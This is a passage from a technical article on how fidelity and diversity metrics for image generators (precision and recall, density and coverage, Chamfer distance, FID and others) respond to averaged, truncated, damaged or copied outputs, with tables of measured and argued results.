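The point at the centre is the average of the five real points, and it raises density more than any other generated point. Something similar should happen with many features. Suppose the data have no clusters and all real images are about equally far apart. If V is the total variance, that distance is √(2V), so the ball around each real image has about that radius. A pair average is only √(1.5V) from a typical real image, so it falls inside nearly every ball, and precision and density are high. Two pair averages are only √V apart, so the balls around them are too small to reach the real images, and recall is near zero.

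The truncated StyleGAN2-ADA faces that Chen tested show the same pattern, since truncation, like averaging, makes outputs more typical:

| Truncation setting | Precision | Density | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.817 | 0.964 | 0.750 |
| 0.9 | 0.876 | 1.169 | 0.698 |
| 0.7 | 0.931 | 1.604 | 0.506 |
| 0.5 | 0.963 | 1.944 | 0.221 |

Judged by precision or density alone, the most truncated faces would seem the best. Density is very sensitive to lost variety, but losing variety improves the density score. A test based on density detected the 5% shrinkage in 96% of trials, compared with 68% for recall and 18% for coverage.

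Precision also depends on the choice of k. For the one-step generator iMF-XL/2, Vashist and colleagues measured a precision of 0.52 with k = 1 and 0.99 with k = 50. Real photographs had a precision of only 0.51 with k = 1, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean the images are poor.

A real ball contains no generated image only if the k images nearest its centre are all real. When the real and generated sets are equally large and come from the same distribution, the chance of that is about 1/2^k, so perfect output should have coverage of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.97 for k = 1, 3 and 5. Vashist and colleagues measured exactly these values for iMF-XL/2 on Inception features. By this measure, the generator covered the photographs as well as other photographs would, although it did much worse than the best generators on DINOv2 features.

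### Damage that leaves precision and recall almost unchanged

Vashist and colleagues also tested whether these metrics respond to visible damage. They encoded 5,000 photographs from LAION, a large collection of web images, with the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, added random noise to the codes, and decoded them. They then compared the results with the undamaged originals using DINOv2 features, and repeated the test on ImageNet with Inception-v3 features.

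| Metric | LAION, least noise | LAION, most noise | ImageNet, least noise | ImageNet, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Density | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Chamfer fidelity distance | 31.38 | 34.96 | 8.79 | 10.57 |
| Chamfer coverage distance | 31.40 | 35.03 | 8.74 | 10.30 |

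Precision and recall barely changed because the damaged images stayed inside the balls. The test is unusually favourable to these images because the reference contains the original of each one. New images with the same damage, rather than damaged copies, might get a lower precision.

### Chamfer distance

The last two rows are for Chamfer distance, which Vashist and colleagues proposed in November 2026. It measures fidelity as the average distance from each generated image to its nearest real one, and coverage as the average distance from each real image to its nearest generated one. Neither measurement uses balls. Researchers can average over several nearest neighbours instead of one.

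For the pentagons, the fidelity distance is (1 + 5 × 0.664)/6 = 0.72 and the coverage distance is 0.66. Both distances would be 0 for identical sets, so Chamfer distance distinguishes the two sets. It also rose steadily as the damage increased in the noise test.

Because the metric measures closeness to real images, even a damaged copy of a reference image can score better than a new, undamaged photograph. In a separate test with the same network and three neighbours per image, undamaged ImageNet photographs had a fidelity distance of 11.21 from 10,000 other photographs. The most heavily damaged copies in the test above had a lower, and so better, distance of 10.57, although they were compared with only 5,000 reference images.

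Copied photographs that are not in the reference set score like any other real photographs, and repeating them barely changes the distances. When Vashist and colleagues included five copies of each photograph, the fidelity distance rose from 11.21 to 11.26 and the coverage distance from 10.09 to 10.53. Recall fell from 0.713 to 0, but only because each image's nearest neighbours were its own duplicates, which reduced the radius of its ball to zero.

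Averages may score well for the same reason that averaged digits outscored real ones on the Parzen estimate. Vashist and colleagues did not test them, so what follows is an argument. If all real images are about equally far apart, the distances are:

| Generated features | Distance to a real image | Relative to new real images |
|---|---|---|
| New real images | √(2V) | 100% |
| Pair averages | √(1.5V) | 87% |
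| The mean, repeated | √V | 71% |

These distances apply in both directions, so the averages would score better than real photographs on both fidelity and coverage. A generator that always produced the mean would score best. Scoring fidelity and coverage separately would not help, because both scores would be wrong.

The argument depends on two conditions. The first is that the data are not strongly clustered. Let W be the variance within clusters and B the variance between them. A real image is about √(2W) from others in its cluster, while the average of two images from different clusters is about √(1.5W + 0.5B) from images in either cluster. The average is therefore closer than a real image only if B is smaller than W. If 80% of the variance lies between clusters, the average is 32% further away. Averages of images from the same cluster would still be closer than real images.

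The second condition concerns the length of the feature vectors. In their main comparison, Vashist and colleagues rescale all vectors to length 1, which undoes the shortening caused by averaging. If two typical images have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the rescaled average of a pair is 8% closer to other images than a typical image is, compared with 13% without rescaling. If typical images are at right angles, the rescaled average is no closer than a typical image.

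The published evidence is mixed. Majhi and Bagchi's test with a ten-dimensional bell curve supports the fidelity half of the argument, because samples from a narrower curve were closer to the data than held-out samples were. On Inception features, 10,000 images from iMF-XL/2 had a fidelity distance of 10.50 and real photographs 10.59, so the generated images were slightly closer to real photographs than other real photographs were. On DINOv2 features the order is reversed. The average photograph was 26.80 from the nearest of 50,000 others, while the best generator in the benchmark scored 28.72 even though its images were compared with 100,000 photographs. Replacing Inception-v3 may therefore reduce the problem. Scoring averages of DINOv2 features directly would show whether the formula rejects them, and scoring blended photographs would show whether the metric rejects blended images.

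Cancelling mixtures are less likely to score well on Chamfer distance, because errors cannot offset each other in an average of per-image distances, though the two-humped mixture would still pass. Noise matched only to the overall mean and covariance could score badly, because it need not lie near any photograph. But the noise that Alfarra and colleagues made to imitate the Inception features of individual photographs would score well.

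FID is also better than Chamfer distance at detecting wrong proportions. Vashist and colleagues kept all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a set of photographs but raised the share of 100 of them from 10% to 20%. FID rose from 0.76 to 1.32, while the coverage distance moved only from 10.09 to 10.10. When the share was 90%, FID was 26.64 and the coverage distance was 11.14. Recall improved from 0.711 to 0.740.

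### The case that all fidelity and diversity metrics are flawed

Räisä and colleagues argued in 2025 that every current metric of fidelity or diversity is flawed. They turned failures reported in earlier papers into simple tests with known answers and added some new tests. They tested six pairs of metrics, including precision and recall, density and coverage, and later variants meant to fix them, and every metric failed many of the tests.

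In one test, the real data form two separate clusters and the generated data form one wide blob that covers both, which resembles a cancelling mixture in reverse. In another, the real and generated points lie on the surfaces of two spheres of different sizes. The surfaces never touch, so fidelity and diversity should both be low. In high dimensions, many metrics give the right answer in only one case, some when the generated sphere is larger and others when it is smaller.

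Chamfer distance appeared after that study, but we can work out how it would do on the sphere test. Points on a sphere of radius 1 in many dimensions are about 1.41 apart. If the generated sphere has a radius of 0.5, its points are about 1.12 from the real ones, so both Chamfer distances are better than they would be for new real points. Chamfer distance therefore fails the test, for the same reason that averages may score well.

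Some of Räisä and colleagues' tests are strict because they require a metric to come close to 0 or 1 in extreme cases, so that its value is meaningful on its own. A metric that fails them can still rank generators usefully if researchers also report the score of held-out images. The failures on spheres and clusters are more serious because they can reverse a ranking.

The people who propose metrics partly agree. Vashist and colleagues reach the same conclusion about metrics that use balls, but they attribute the problem to the balls, not to measuring fidelity and coverage separately. Yang and colleagues say that FDr^k should not replace human evaluation. Their human study can't show which metric is better, because the FD-loss training that people preferred improved both FID and FDr^k. Chen recommends reporting a test and the direction of the error alongside any single score.

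Räisä and colleagues want new metrics tested on a wide range of known failures before anyone relies on them. So far, most of the evidence for each metric comes from tests its inventors chose. The table below instead shows how the metrics score the four cases. "Accepts" means that the outputs score about as well as real images or better. The copies are a large stored set of different training photographs.

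| Metric | Noise | Averages | Cancelling mixtures | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KID | Accepts (measured) | Nearly accepts (argued) | Accepts if third moments also agree (proved) | Accepts (argued) |
| FDr^k | Rejects if matched to one network only (argued) | Rejects blurry class averages (measured); averaged features untested | Accepts if errors cancel in every network (proved) | Accepts (argued) |
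| CMMD | Rejects if matched to Inception-v3 only (argued) | Nearly accepts if embeddings have length 1 (argued) | Nearly accepts if embeddings have length 1 (argued) | Accepts (argued) |
| MIND | Loses 69% of its value under moment matching (measured) | Penalises (argued); weak on 5% shrinkage (measured) | Never exactly zero (proved), but can be very small (argued) | Accepts (argued) |
| ZID | Rejects (measured) | Rejects (argued from 5% shrinkage, measured) | Rejects a similar two-peaked set (measured) | Accepts if they are not in the reference (argued) |
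| Precision and recall | Can accept moment-matched sets (proved by the pentagons) | Precision rises and recall falls (argued; measured for truncation) | Can accept (argued) | Accepts (measured) |
| Density and coverage | Can accept moment-matched sets (proved by the pentagons) | Density rises (argued; measured for truncation) | Can accept (argued) | Accepts (argued) |
| Chamfer distance | Accepts if matched image by image (argued) | Can score better than real images (argued) | Fidelity errors cannot cancel (proved); accepts the two-humped mixture (argued) | Accepts (measured) |
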